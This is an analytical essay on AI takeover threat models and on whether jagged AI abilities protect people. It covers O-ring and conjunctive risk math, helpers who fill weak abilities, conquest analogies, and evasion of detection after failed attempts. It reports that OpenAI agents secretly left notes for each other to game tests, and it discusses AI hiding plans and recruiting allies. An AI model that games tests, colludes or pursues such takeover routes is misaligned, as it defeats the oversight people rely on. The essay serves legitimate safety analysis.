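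In this scenario, once AI had automated research, companies would turn to the work they had neglected and automate it quickly. Teachers and novelists would then see a more sudden change than programmers. Some weaknesses would look difficult to fix for years mainly because nobody had tried very hard.

Paleka may have underestimated how much companies would care about customers in the meantime. By late 2026, companies were also working on office tasks, protein design and the use of ordinary software. But Paleka's prediction could still hold for skills that neither customers nor AI researchers need much, and persuading hostile people over several months may be one of them. If so, slow progress on persuasion before AI automates research would be poor evidence that progress will be slow afterwards.

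Paleka also gives a reason the second phase might be less sudden. Large increases in pretraining used to improve nearly every skill at once, but the skills that remain are more specialized and less related to each other. Each might need its own data and training, even with AI doing the work.

### What if research needs the missing ability?

An AI can't easily fix a weakness that also makes it a bad researcher. Greenblatt thinks decisions about very large experiments are the hardest part of AI research to check, because a company can run only a few such experiments. A model can practice on thousands of tiny training runs, but a choice that works well in those may fail at full size. If AI is bad at these decisions, it will also be slow to develop a successor that is good at them.

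Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a September discussion, brought together three people who train models for a living. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the discussion, Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten raised the most serious version of this problem, that further progress might need a fundamentally new method which current AI might be unable to invent. His example is OpenAI's decision, which didn't come from optimizing an existing measure, to pursue intelligence by predicting the next token of a huge collection of text while DeepMind was pursuing it through games.

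John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said new models impress people at first and then start to seem slow-witted. Schulman thought this cycle might repeat more often than people expect because models still lack judgment in research and engineering. Even so, Schulman thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three to four years. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra thought a self-improving AI would have to set goals, judge its results and choose new goals for a long time without going off course. Millidge also worried that AI might excel on every benchmark and still never quite handle the real world.

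Greenblatt suggests that companies can work around the problem of large experiments by making their biggest training runs smaller, so that they can do more of them, and by getting better at predicting large results from small ones. Smaller runs produce a somewhat weaker final model, but companies already seem to accept this trade-off. Greenblatt thinks their preference for smaller models that they can train more often is one reason the price per token has stayed fairly flat since GPT-4, despite several years of scaling.

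People can also supply the missing judgment while AI does the rest. Suppose fixing this weakness would take ten years of research at the old pace, and one of those years is spent on decisions only people can make well. If AI does the other nine years' work 100 times as fast, the fix takes about 13 months. So the weakness would delay its own repair but not prevent it. O'Neill's version is harder to overcome, because people might also take many years to find the new method.

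Poor judgment about large experiments would also delay progress on any other weakness that takes large experiments to fix, whether in vision or planning. A weakness in a skill that research doesn't require, such as counting objects in photographs, would not cause this delay.

The most important weakness still limiting AI's capacity for takeover, failing to notice its own mistakes, would also seriously hamper an AI researcher. A research agent that accepted bad results would waste huge amounts of computing power and carry its errors into later experiments. If AI does automate research without people to check it, it will probably already be much better at catching its own mistakes, at least in technical work. Persuasion and concealment could still lag, since an AI can do excellent research without being good at either.

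## Does a takeover need competence in everything?

An AI's weakness at persuasion or concealment might protect people from a takeover. One bad weakness could ruin an attempt that requires all the relevant abilities, but weaknesses would hardly matter if one superhuman ability were enough.

### All needed, or one enough?

In the all-needed model, a takeover attempt fails if the system lacks any required ability. Morris and colleagues lean toward this model when they suggest that very jagged systems may remain specialists that depend on people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly argues that systems are hardest to control when they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A robotic lawn mower is highly autonomous but lacks the other two, so it is easy to control. Even a self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible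 risk of loss of control, because it can only drive.

In the one-suffices model, a system needs only one sufficiently strong ability to take over. People who hold this view usually mention persuasion, hacking or some kind of engineering. They see jaggedness as bad news because a very uneven system could become dangerous long before it matched people at everything.

The estimated chance of takeover depends heavily on whether a system needs all the relevant abilities or only one. Suppose there are six, and a system has an independent 10% chance of succeeding with each. If it needs all six, its chance of taking over is one in a million (0.1⁶). If it needs only one, its chance is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶).

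*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the general rule that a disaster requiring several conditions can't be more likely than the least likely of them, while a disaster requiring any one of several is at least as likely as the most likely. Joseph Carlsmith's model of existential risk from power-seeking AI is of the first kind, and so is the main argument of *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which breaks a fast AI catastrophe into a chain of six conditions. But that paper also allows for shorter paths that begin with knowledge or control and skip the early steps.

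The idea that competence in one area is enough is more convincing for disasters than for takeovers. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that the abilities needed for a catastrophe could appear anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. That seems right, but a catastrophe need not leave AI in control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. A system that was superhuman only at hacking might cause the bounded kind. To keep control afterwards, it would also have to deal with people unplugging machines and rebuilding networks.

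In *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant imagines an AI that trades shares so well that it gathers a significant part of the world's wealth. Another replies that people would close the stock markets before they let one trader dominate them. Great skill at trading isn't enough for a takeover if other people can change the rules of the market.

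Researchers don't agree on what a takeover would require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a system would probably need a range of advanced capabilities, but that experts disagree about which combination and at what level. Stix and colleagues compared definitions of loss of control and found that some assume superintelligence, while Stuart Russell's definition requires only a "sufficiently capable machine." Tests of current models don't resolve this disagreement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak evidence that today's models have the relevant properties, and attributes this to immature tests rather than low risk.

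The uncertainty could mislead people in either direction. They might take comfort from low scores on an ability that a takeover doesn't need. AI might also be terrible at something essential that nobody has thought to measure, which would make people safer than they realize.

### The O-ring model

Economists have a standard way to describe work in which every part has to go right. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production in which workers can make mistakes in any of several tasks. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one kind of component, its O-rings, failed. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, applies the model to AI. If q₁ to q_n are a system's chances of getting each part right, then:

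chance of success = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n

Suppose a takeover attempt depends on six abilities. One system has a 0.99 chance of doing well enough at each of five of them but only a 0.2 chance at the sixth. Its overall chance is 0.99⁵ × 0.2, or 0.19. A second system has a 0.75 chance at each of the six, which gives 0.75⁶, or 0.18. One serious weakness therefore lowers the overall chance about as much as being mediocre at everything.

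The two systems are equally likely to succeed today, but improving a single ability could help the first much more. If developers raise the first system's weak ability to 0.99, its overall chance of success rises to 94%, whereas raising one of the second system's abilities to 0.99 increases its chance to only 23%.

Multiplying the chances assumes that successes are independent. But an easy situation might let a system succeed at everything, while a hard one might make it fail at several things together. If the second system's successes always coincided, its overall chance would be 75% instead of 18%. The first system could never do better than 20%, because it needs its worst ability. One severe weakness therefore protects more dependably than many mild ones, as long as it lasts.

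The O-ring model also assumes that a firm can't substitute several low-skill workers for one high-skill worker, as the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains. That assumption often fails for AI. If a system has a 20% chance of solving a coding problem, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of producing at least one working solution, which it can use if it can tell which one works. It can't retry as easily when it is trying to persuade a suspicious official, because the official will remember the failed attempts.

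More generally, Coey distinguishes work where one success is enough, such as a mathematical proof, from work where one mistake could cause irreversible harm. The best performance matters most in the first case, and the worst performance in the second. A takeover attempt probably includes both kinds of work. A hacker may need only one way into a network, but one careless message could expose the whole plan.

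Coey argues that waiting to worry about AI until it matches people at its worst ability is nearly the opposite of cautious, because by then a jagged system will be far better than people at nearly everything else. Waiting is also a problem because, in the O-ring numbers, the first system becomes dangerous as soon as something makes up for its weakness, even if its own ability never improves.

### What could fill a weak part?

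Coey's model allows for help. If people can take over whichever tasks they do better than the AI, each part of the work gets the higher of the two chances:

chance of success = max(q₁ᴬᴵ, q₁ᴴ) × … × max(q_nᴬᴵ, q_nᴴ)

Coey is writing about businesses, but a hostile system could use helpers too. If a helper has an 80% chance of succeeding at the uneven system's weak task, the system's overall chance of success rises from 19% to 76%, even though the helper is less reliable at that task than the system is at the other five.

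Ordinary software is the simplest kind of help. It can keep records, do calculations and measure things in pictures. But it works best on narrow tasks that somebody can specify exactly, and no program can reliably get a stranger to trust it. A tool is also of little use if the system accepts its bad results, as the agents on ActiveVision showed. And if the software runs on another company's computers, that company keeps logs and can cut off access.

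People could supply physical work, local knowledge or a trusted face that an AI system lacks. Some might help for money and others because the system had deceived them. A commenter in *Superintelligence 8* suggests that a system with plenty of money and only human-level social skills could probably get AI researchers to help it. If so, a takeover might not require superhuman persuasion. People might also give a system power without any persuasion. *Slopworld 2035* tells a story in which AI less capable than people disempowers them because of hype, greed and overconfidence.

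But people can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. Suppose each human helper has a 10% chance of reporting the system, and a single report ends the attempt. With one helper, the uneven system's chance of success falls from 76% to 68%. With ten it falls to 27%, and with fourteen to 17%, which is lower than if the system did everything alone. The system could lower the risk by telling each helper very little, but then the helpers would be less able to notice and correct its mistakes.

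Other AI models are more worrying helpers because a system could run thousands of copies of them, though they might refuse requests or report them. In August, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described how OpenAI's internal agents had secretly left notes for each other in a software package manager to help each other do well on tests. The company took more than a month to find out. The agents were capable enough to cooperate, but their scheme eventually broke the package manager they depended on.

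Patel doubted that agents trained to work as a team inside one company would join a worldwide conspiracy. Greenblatt replied that different companies' models have partly shared origins, and that companies might let their agents share memory. To show how persistent a model's traits can be, he said that Google DeepMind's models kept describing themselves as failures, and that the data used to start training new models passed the habit on even after researchers had removed every obvious example.

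Similar models can cooperate more easily, but they are less useful to each other. Two models with the same training history are more likely to have the same goals and to miss the same mistakes. Anthropic saw this on a small scale when it gave its shopkeeping agent a boss that ran on the same model. A model from another company would be harder to recruit but might have different blind spots.

A system could also choose a plan that avoids its weak ability. For example, a system that was bad at persuasion could spend its time on work that companies already wanted done. Suppose the alternative plan needs only the five strong abilities but has just a 60% chance of working even if the system does everything right. The overall chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.99⁵, or 57%, three times as high as with the original plan.

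Defenders can respond, though, by building checks around tasks that AI is bad at. A company might require a long in-person conversation before giving anyone access to an important system, much as Pelrine steered KataGo into positions it misjudged. This works only if people know about the weakness and use it before the takeover attempt succeeds.

### Why help is harder to use than it looks

The 76% figure assumes that the system can hand over its weak part cleanly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) predicts that it can be cheaper for companies to let AI do several consecutive steps, including some that people do better, than to pass the work back and forth between people and AI. Data on actual automation fit this prediction, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps next to it.

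A hostile system would face the same costs, and each handover would also risk exposing it. So it might reasonably do some steps itself even if it does them badly. Coey also notes that some jobs are too messy to split up, and that a helper may have to take a whole bundle of tasks or none. Persuasion over several months is probably like this, because whoever has the next conversation needs to know what happened in all the earlier ones.

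The system must also recognize when it needs help. Coey thinks dividing up work may become easy if AI can send a task to a person whenever the person would do it better, but today's models often lack the self-knowledge this requires. If the uneven system called its helper only half the times it should, the weak part would have a 50% chance of success and the whole attempt would have a 48% chance. That is still much higher than the 19% chance without a helper, so even patchy self-knowledge would make helpers very useful.

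How much access people give AI also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares AI's capabilities with people's capacity to monitor, restrict and interrupt it. On this view, people could lose adequate control of AI before it surpasses them at everything. A more limited system could be very hard to control if it ran at a large enough scale or already made important decisions. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting AI systems' access and permissions, partly because nobody understands well enough which abilities matter. That seems sensible, since a system that already has access to something like a company's payroll doesn't need the ability to hack into it.

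### Would research ability be enough?

Bostrom's list of "superpowers" that could help an AI take control resembles the abilities in the all-needed model. *Superintelligence 8* lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if the system is far better at it than the rest of civilization combined. But he doesn't think a system must start with all six, because strong AI research skills might let it build the others, such as social skills.

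The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be to a person as a person is to a mouse. Davis asks what would happen if it were more as an elephant is to a mouse.

Greenblatt makes a different argument, that AI would already be very dangerous if it were superhuman at research and industry but still poor at politics. Such systems could design chips, build the factories that make them, and design and operate robots. The robots could then build more factories, a process he calls an industrial explosion. People would depend on an economy they barely understood.

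Patel used the analogy of a visitor to the eighteenth century who could build steamships, telegraphs and Maxim guns (early machine guns). It wouldn't matter much whether the visitor could also win an argument in Parliament.

The analogy skips the hardest period for the visitor, who would need iron, coal, workers and several years to build the first steamship. A government that felt threatened could seize the workshop at any time. The argument is much stronger if the government wants the steamships and pays for them. Greenblatt expects roughly this to happen with AI. Companies want cheaper chips and countries want stronger armies than their rivals, so AI systems would need to do little persuading to get the resources to make them.

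A system also probably couldn't run so much of the economy while having serious weaknesses. Equipping a robot army involves choosing suppliers, catching the ones who cheat, and finding design faults that may not show up for years. A system that prioritized appearing successful over achieving the actual result could end up with impressive factories whose robots didn't work, which would make it unlikely to succeed at a takeover.

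Supporters of Greenblatt's argument can reply that it is much easier to test whether a robot army works than whether a piece of safety research is sound. Developers could therefore train AI to build robot armies well before they could train it to do good safety research. And if AI were still too sloppy to run factories, people wouldn't have put it in charge of them. This is a good reply, but it means that "research and industry" covers far more than running experiments in a data center. It also includes robotics, logistics, long-term planning and recovery from errors.

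Concealment would matter less in this scenario than in most others, because a system wouldn't need to be very good at hiding its plans if nobody could follow its ordinary work. Greenblatt imagines that people have assigned one AI to report misconduct by the rest. It reports a conspiracy, but either the investigators can't understand the evidence and conclude that nothing is wrong, or the warning comes so late that the only useful response would be to shut down the computers immediately.

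Greenblatt's argument therefore implies that a takeover requires fewer abilities, but still more than one. Political skill seems unnecessary if people want what AI produces, and skill at concealment matters less as AI's work gets harder to understand. But planning and recovering from errors remain essential. A system that still failed to notice its own mistakes would probably struggle to get through an industrial explosion, let alone keep control afterwards. AI's weakness at checking its own work is therefore much more reassuring than its weakness at politics.

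### How gradual progress could bring sudden danger

Even if a takeover needs several abilities, the danger could arrive quickly. The table shows a hypothetical system whose chance of success at each ability rises by ten percentage points a year. In the last column, one of the six abilities stays at 10% until developers fix it in the sixth year.

| Year | Chance of success at each ability | Overall chance if all six rise together | Overall chance if one stays at 10% until year 6 |
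|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 60% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 70% | 12% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 80% | 26% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 90% | 53% | 53% |

When all six abilities improve together, the overall chance of success rises by less than five percentage points in the first two years and by more than forty in the last two. An attempt goes from almost hopeless to more likely than not because the last improvements build on all the earlier ones, without anything unusual happening to any single ability.

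The growth is less surprising in terms of ratios, since the overall chance nearly quadruples between the first and second years and only doubles between the fifth and sixth. Someone who knew which six abilities mattered and could measure them accurately would see the danger coming, but at present nobody can do either very well.

How sudden the change feels also depends on how fast the abilities improve. If a chess program gains 50 rating points a year, then under the standard rating formula its expected score against a particular grandmaster takes about 15 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The grandmaster would have plenty of time to see this reversal coming. AI's recent progress on agent tasks has been far faster, so a similar reversal could take much less time.

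The table's third column also assumes that abilities improve together. One commenter on *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, points out that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything. Another replies that people's abilities are correlated too, but the chance of finding one person who beats 99.9% of workers in every relevant field is still astronomically low.

The reply is right about people, but the comparison with AI is weak because a person has only one lifetime to learn, while developers can keep improving their models at every skill. The strong common factor in benchmark scores also suggests that most abilities will keep rising together. But the correlation is far from perfect, and some abilities will lag behind.

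A lagging ability gives people more time, but the overall chance could then rise more abruptly. In the table's last column, the overall chance is still only 3.3% in the fifth year, when the other five abilities have reached 80%. Fixing the last ability raises the overall chance to 53% within a year. The extra time is valuable if people use it to study the strong abilities and prepare defences. If they treat the low overall chance as a sign that AI is harmless, they will face a much more capable system when the gap closes.

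An otherwise very capable system could also overcome the last weakness holding it back without a better model. A software change like the one that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, or access to a good enough helper, could remove that weakness within days.

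## What do uneven human abilities show about dominance?

Humans are an example of an uneven intelligence that came to dominate others. Chimpanzees are perhaps five times as strong as people and have much denser bones, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). Yet the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends largely on what people decide. If people could dominate other species without being better at everything, perhaps an AI could dominate people that way too.

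The human example is enough to show that a dominant species doesn't have to be best at everything. But every species has uneven abilities, and hardly any dominate the rest. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that leopards kill chimpanzees even though chimpanzees are smarter. To learn anything about AI from the human example, we need to know which abilities led to human dominance and why human weaknesses didn't prevent it.

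### What people are bad at

The best-known case of an ape beating people is a memory test. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) compared two chimpanzees with nine university students. Five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touch screen, then white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. A random guess would be right one time in 120.

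In the hardest version, the numerals stayed visible for only 210 milliseconds, which leaves no time to look around the screen. The students did worse as the time got shorter, but Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, hardly got worse and was right about 79% of the time. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the students hadn't practised at all. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched him after some practice. Other trained students have since beaten him. The test is therefore poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people.

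Other human weaknesses are easier to confirm. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, as AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes, so most can't multiply two six-digit numbers without writing something down.

People are also bad at being unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player with a pattern will lose to anyone who spots it, so the best strategy is to mix heads and tails at random in the right proportions. *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins, 2016) reports that chimpanzees can settle on those proportions faster than people do.

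People also overestimate how well they understand things. Someone may feel sure they know how a flush toilet works until they have to explain it. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes this "illusion of explanatory depth" as a general feature of human thinking. The illusion didn't stop people from dominating other animals, even though it resembles AI systems' failure to notice their own mistakes, the weakness that looks most important for takeover.

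### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks were about space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved communicating, learning from a demonstration and working out what another person was looking at or trying to do. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on some individual tasks.

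| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward when its hiding place moves | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. The biggest difference was in learning by watching someone else. If people were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on both kinds of task.

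The children also did better on several physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might instead specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. The study also compares apes with toddlers, so it shows where human children start but provides little evidence about adults. Adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems, but partly because other people have taught them for years.

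### How copying made up for weak individuals

To measure copying more directly, researchers show an animal one of two ways to open a puzzle box and see whether it opens the box the same way. Henrich and Tennie, in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, review a study with eight such tasks. Two-year-old children copied the method they saw on their first try. The other apes showed signs of copying only when the researchers combined all of the apes' attempts, and then only on half the tasks.

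Small differences in how reliably a species copies skills matter a lot over many generations. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on a skill intact, the skill has a 90% chance of surviving for ten generations. At 90% per generation, that chance falls to 35%, and at 50% it falls to about one in a thousand. A species that copies well can build on old skills instead of having to keep rediscovering them, and anthropologists call the result cumulative culture.

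Henrich (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, argues that accumulated cultural knowledge explains human success much better than individual intelligence does. For example, the Burke and Wills expedition set out across Australia in 1860 and got stuck along Cooper's Creek, where the explorers couldn't hunt or fish well enough to feed themselves. They had seen local people make bread from an aquatic fern called nardoo, but nardoo is toxic unless the cook grinds, leaches and heats it properly. The explorers didn't know the whole method, and Burke and Wills died, though local teenagers knew how to find food there.

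A recipe can work even if nobody understands it. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which cooks remove by leaching and toasting the root at length. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that cyanide can cause serious harm over time even in amounts too small to taste. A clever cook who judged by taste might therefore stop too early, but would be safe copying the traditional method exactly. Culture can protect people from mistakes they don't notice, although it may take generations of illness to find the right recipe.

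Culture also depends on having enough people to learn from. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia, leaving a population of about 4,000. Over thousands of years the Tasmanians lost or never developed fishing, bone tools and cold-weather clothing, and ended up with only about 24 kinds of tool. People across the strait in Victoria had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more. Henrich blames the small population. Tasmania is only one case, and its climate and food supply might also explain some of the difference.

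A laboratory experiment supports his explanation. Volunteers tried to reproduce a picture with complicated image-editing software, after seeing the work and notes of either one predecessor or five. By the tenth generation of volunteers, everyone who had learned from five people was more skilled than everyone who had learned from one.

Cooperation also explains much of human dominance. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces cumulative culture to hunter-gatherers living and working with people outside their families, dividing up tasks and moving often between camps. New ideas could spread widely, and nobody had to be good at everything. Tools then made up for many of the remaining weaknesses, as written numbers do for poor memory and spears do for weak arms.

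### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

People have also come to dominate other people despite serious disadvantages. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* discusses three conquerors from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops when he attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in about six years.

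The conquistadors' weapons were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly. Some of their guns took two minutes to reload, and many of the Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as largely a diplomatic process, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. If that is right, an AI wouldn't have to start out stronger than the rest of the world combined, because it could begin with a modest advantage and gather support.

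Historians object that the usual story gives the Spaniards too much credit. Less than 1% of the attackers at Tenochtitlán were Spanish, according to *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Most were Nahuas, many of them former subjects of the Aztecs. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part. Fighting in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years. The idea of an astonishing victory comes largely from veterans promoting themselves.

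Kokotajlo's account already includes 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so this objection doesn't refute his model, but it does change the lesson for AI. Most of Cortés's army joined him because they already hated the Aztecs, but he couldn't rely on that hatred. When the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 in one battle, tens of thousands of allies went home. They came back in July, once the defenders were retreating. An AI might find similar divisions among companies or countries, but its human allies could also leave at the first setback.

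Disease is a harder objection to answer. Some critics think European diseases explain most of the American conquests. In Mexico, smallpox killed many people on all sides and wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. Kokotajlo's reply that disease didn't help Afonso is a good one, but Afonso mostly took ports rather than conquering whole civilizations. None of the three cases shows a tiny force conquering a large, healthy empire by itself.

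The examples also leave out most of the failures. Kokotajlo estimates that six to twelve other Spanish parties wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or other causes. Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same.

The conquerors had too few soldiers, didn't speak the local languages and often didn't know where they were. Their allies made up for much of this. But the conquerors could still make long plans, judge whom to trust and recognize when a plan was failing, so their success is no evidence that a conqueror can manage without those abilities.

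### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Human weaknesses were unusually small obstacles to dominance. For example, hunting mammoths didn't require memorizing five numerals in a fifth of a second. People are also reasonably competent at most of the abilities that dominance did require, partly because human abilities tend to be correlated, as Mitchell notes. If a takeover attempt works like the O-ring model, a weakness in one necessary ability matters much more than several weaknesses elsewhere, so an AI that is terrible at noticing its own mistakes could be at a greater disadvantage than a person who is terrible at arithmetic.

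People also had a very long time to make mistakes. *Homo sapiens* is perhaps 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. For most of the time before farming, people had many of the same mental strengths they have now but far less power over other species. When one band ate the wrong plant or chose a bad place to spend the winter, other bands survived.

An AI might get very few attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If people respond to the first failure by shutting the system down for good, the chance stays at 1%. The real figure would probably be in between, since people might miss a failed attempt, or stop one company's system while another company's keeps running.

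Animals also had no way to study human weaknesses and plan around them. Chimpanzees, for example, never worked out that people are bad at matching pennies. People can test an AI for years, keep a frozen copy and train an attacker against it, as researchers did with KataGo. This could be a large advantage, but only if they find a useful weakness in time. Inca armies became better at fighting cavalry once they were used to horses, but by then they had lost much of their strength.

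### What AI could inherit

AI may not need thousands of years, because it can start with what people have already learned. A reply in the discussion *How smart are humans* argues that if passing on knowledge made people dominant, AI should have a much larger advantage. Training a student to the level of an outstanding expert takes years, and most students never get there. An AI company can copy its best model as many times as its computers allow, and every copy has the same skills from the start.

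Copying a finished model is easier than sharing what each copy learns afterwards. Today, that learning is shared mainly through written notes or a later round of training. Copies may also come up with fewer new ideas. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three drivers of innovation: contact between people, accurate copying and a variety of ideas. Identical models have plenty of contact and copy accurately, but their ideas may not vary enough. Developers could get more variety by training models differently or giving them different jobs.

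AI can also use human tools and institutions, such as writing and banking, without having to invent them, and it can read most of what people have published. AI Impacts guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating with each other. But it also argues that a person's power depends heavily on their place in society, such as whether anyone employs them or listens to them. People could refuse AI systems many of the rights and positions that make knowledge useful.

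Some knowledge also isn't written down. A factory is the product of everyone who designed and improved it, and even its owner may not be able to explain how all of it works. An AI that took control and lost the workers' cooperation could, like the Tasmanians, lose the ability to make things its predecessors had made. To avoid this, it would have to learn the workers' skills beforehand or keep enough people working.

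Institutions designed for people may also work badly for AI. A bank requires a second signature because people make careless mistakes and are sometimes dishonest, and a second person usually has different blind spots. Two copies of one model might both approve the same bad payment. Coey writes in *On Jaggedness* that AI may be uneven in an alien way that human institutions aren't built to handle. People usually raise this as a concern about using AI safely, but it would also be a problem for an AI that relied on those institutions to catch its errors.

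The human example therefore shows that remaining better than AI at something wouldn't be enough to keep people safe. It doesn't show which abilities would be enough for AI to become dominant. In people, the most important abilities seem to have been those that let a group acquire others, especially learning from each other and working together. Tests that examine one model at a time could miss these. A thousand agents that shared their discoveries well might be much more capable than we would expect from their individual scores.

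## How long would unreliability protect people?

A weakness that makes an AI system's takeover attempts fail could protect people for several years or for almost no time. The duration depends on how many abilities a takeover needs, how quickly the weakest of them improves, and whether people notice a failed attempt and stop the system before it tries again.

### When the protective window opens and ends

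Unreliability starts to protect people when a system's strongest abilities could do great harm. The protection ends when the weakest ability that a takeover needs is good enough, either on its own or with the help of tools or helpers.

How long unreliability protects people depends on how much risk they accept. In the O-ring example, the uneven system's sixth ability, at 20%, holds its overall chance of success down to 19%. If people count a 50% chance of success as serious, the sixth ability has to reach about 53%, which takes about four years at eight percentage points a year. If they count 20% as serious, it only has to reach 21%, and the protection ends within two months. If they count a 10% chance of losing control as serious, the protection has already ended, since the system's chance of success is 19%.

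Access can end the window sooner than training does, since a good enough helper could make up for the weak ability straight away.

The average length of the window can also be misleading. Suppose each year there is a 25% chance that some advance removes the weakness all at once. The window would again last about four years on average, but a quarter of the time it would end in the first year, and about a third of the time it would last more than four. People can plan around steady improvement much more easily than around a jump that might come at any time.

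### Six possible windows

If a takeover needs only one ability, weaknesses in other abilities don't lengthen the window. It lasts only while the strongest ability is good enough to do great harm but not good enough to win control. The table combines both views of what a takeover needs with the three ways weak spots could develop.

| Abilities needed | Weak spots | Length of the window | What people could do in it |
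|---|---|---|---|
| All | Persist | Many years, unless something makes up for the missing ability | Limit access to helpers and tools, and use AI widely under supervision |
| All | Close gradually | Perhaps a few years, with some warning | Track the weakest needed ability and agree in advance what to do at each level |
| All | Close abruptly | Unpredictable, and it could end within days | Rely on defences that are already in place |
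| One | Persist | Short, however bad the system is at other things | Restrict the strongest ability and protect its likely targets |
| One | Close gradually | Short, for the same reason | The same, without waiting for weaker abilities to catch up |
| One | Close abruptly | Short, or none if the same advance also lifts the strongest ability | Very little that they haven't already done |

Even a single ability would have to work when it mattered, and AI systems may take two years or more to go from 50% to 99% reliability. That delay protects people only if the system can't keep trying, because a system that can fail safely doesn't need to be 99% reliable.

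A takeover seems to require several abilities, though perhaps not political skill. Many of the weaknesses that researchers have tracked since 2024 disappeared over a period of months, which is faster than most plans assume. If the weaknesses that matter for a takeover follow the same pattern, unreliability might protect people for a year or two. That protection could last much longer if nobody finds a good way to train judgment, or end sooner if AI automates AI research in the next few years, as several forecasters expect.

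### What happens after a failed attempt?

Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p. If it fails, people notice and permanently stop the system with chance d. Otherwise the system tries again. The chance that it gets another try is (1 − p)(1 − d), so its chance of eventually succeeding is:

p + p(1 − p)(1 − d) + p(1 − p)²(1 − d)² + … = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 2% and d is 50%, the system eventually succeeds about 4% of the time. If d is only 1%, it succeeds about 67% of the time, even though each attempt is still just as likely to fail.

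| Chance that one attempt succeeds | People stop 90% of failures | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 17% | 67% |
| 20% | 22% | 33% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

The odds of eventual success are the odds of success on a single attempt divided by d, so halving the chance of stopping the system after a failed attempt doubles its odds. Unreliability therefore protects people mainly when they notice failures and act on them.

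Good detection can't replace unreliability either. If an attempt has a 50% chance of working, catching every failed attempt still leaves a 50% chance of takeover. Better monitoring is most valuable while AI is still bad at something it needs for takeover.

Several assumptions in the formula could make the real risk higher or lower:

- The chance of success stays the same. A system that learned from each failure would do better next time, while people who learned from it would make the next attempt harder.
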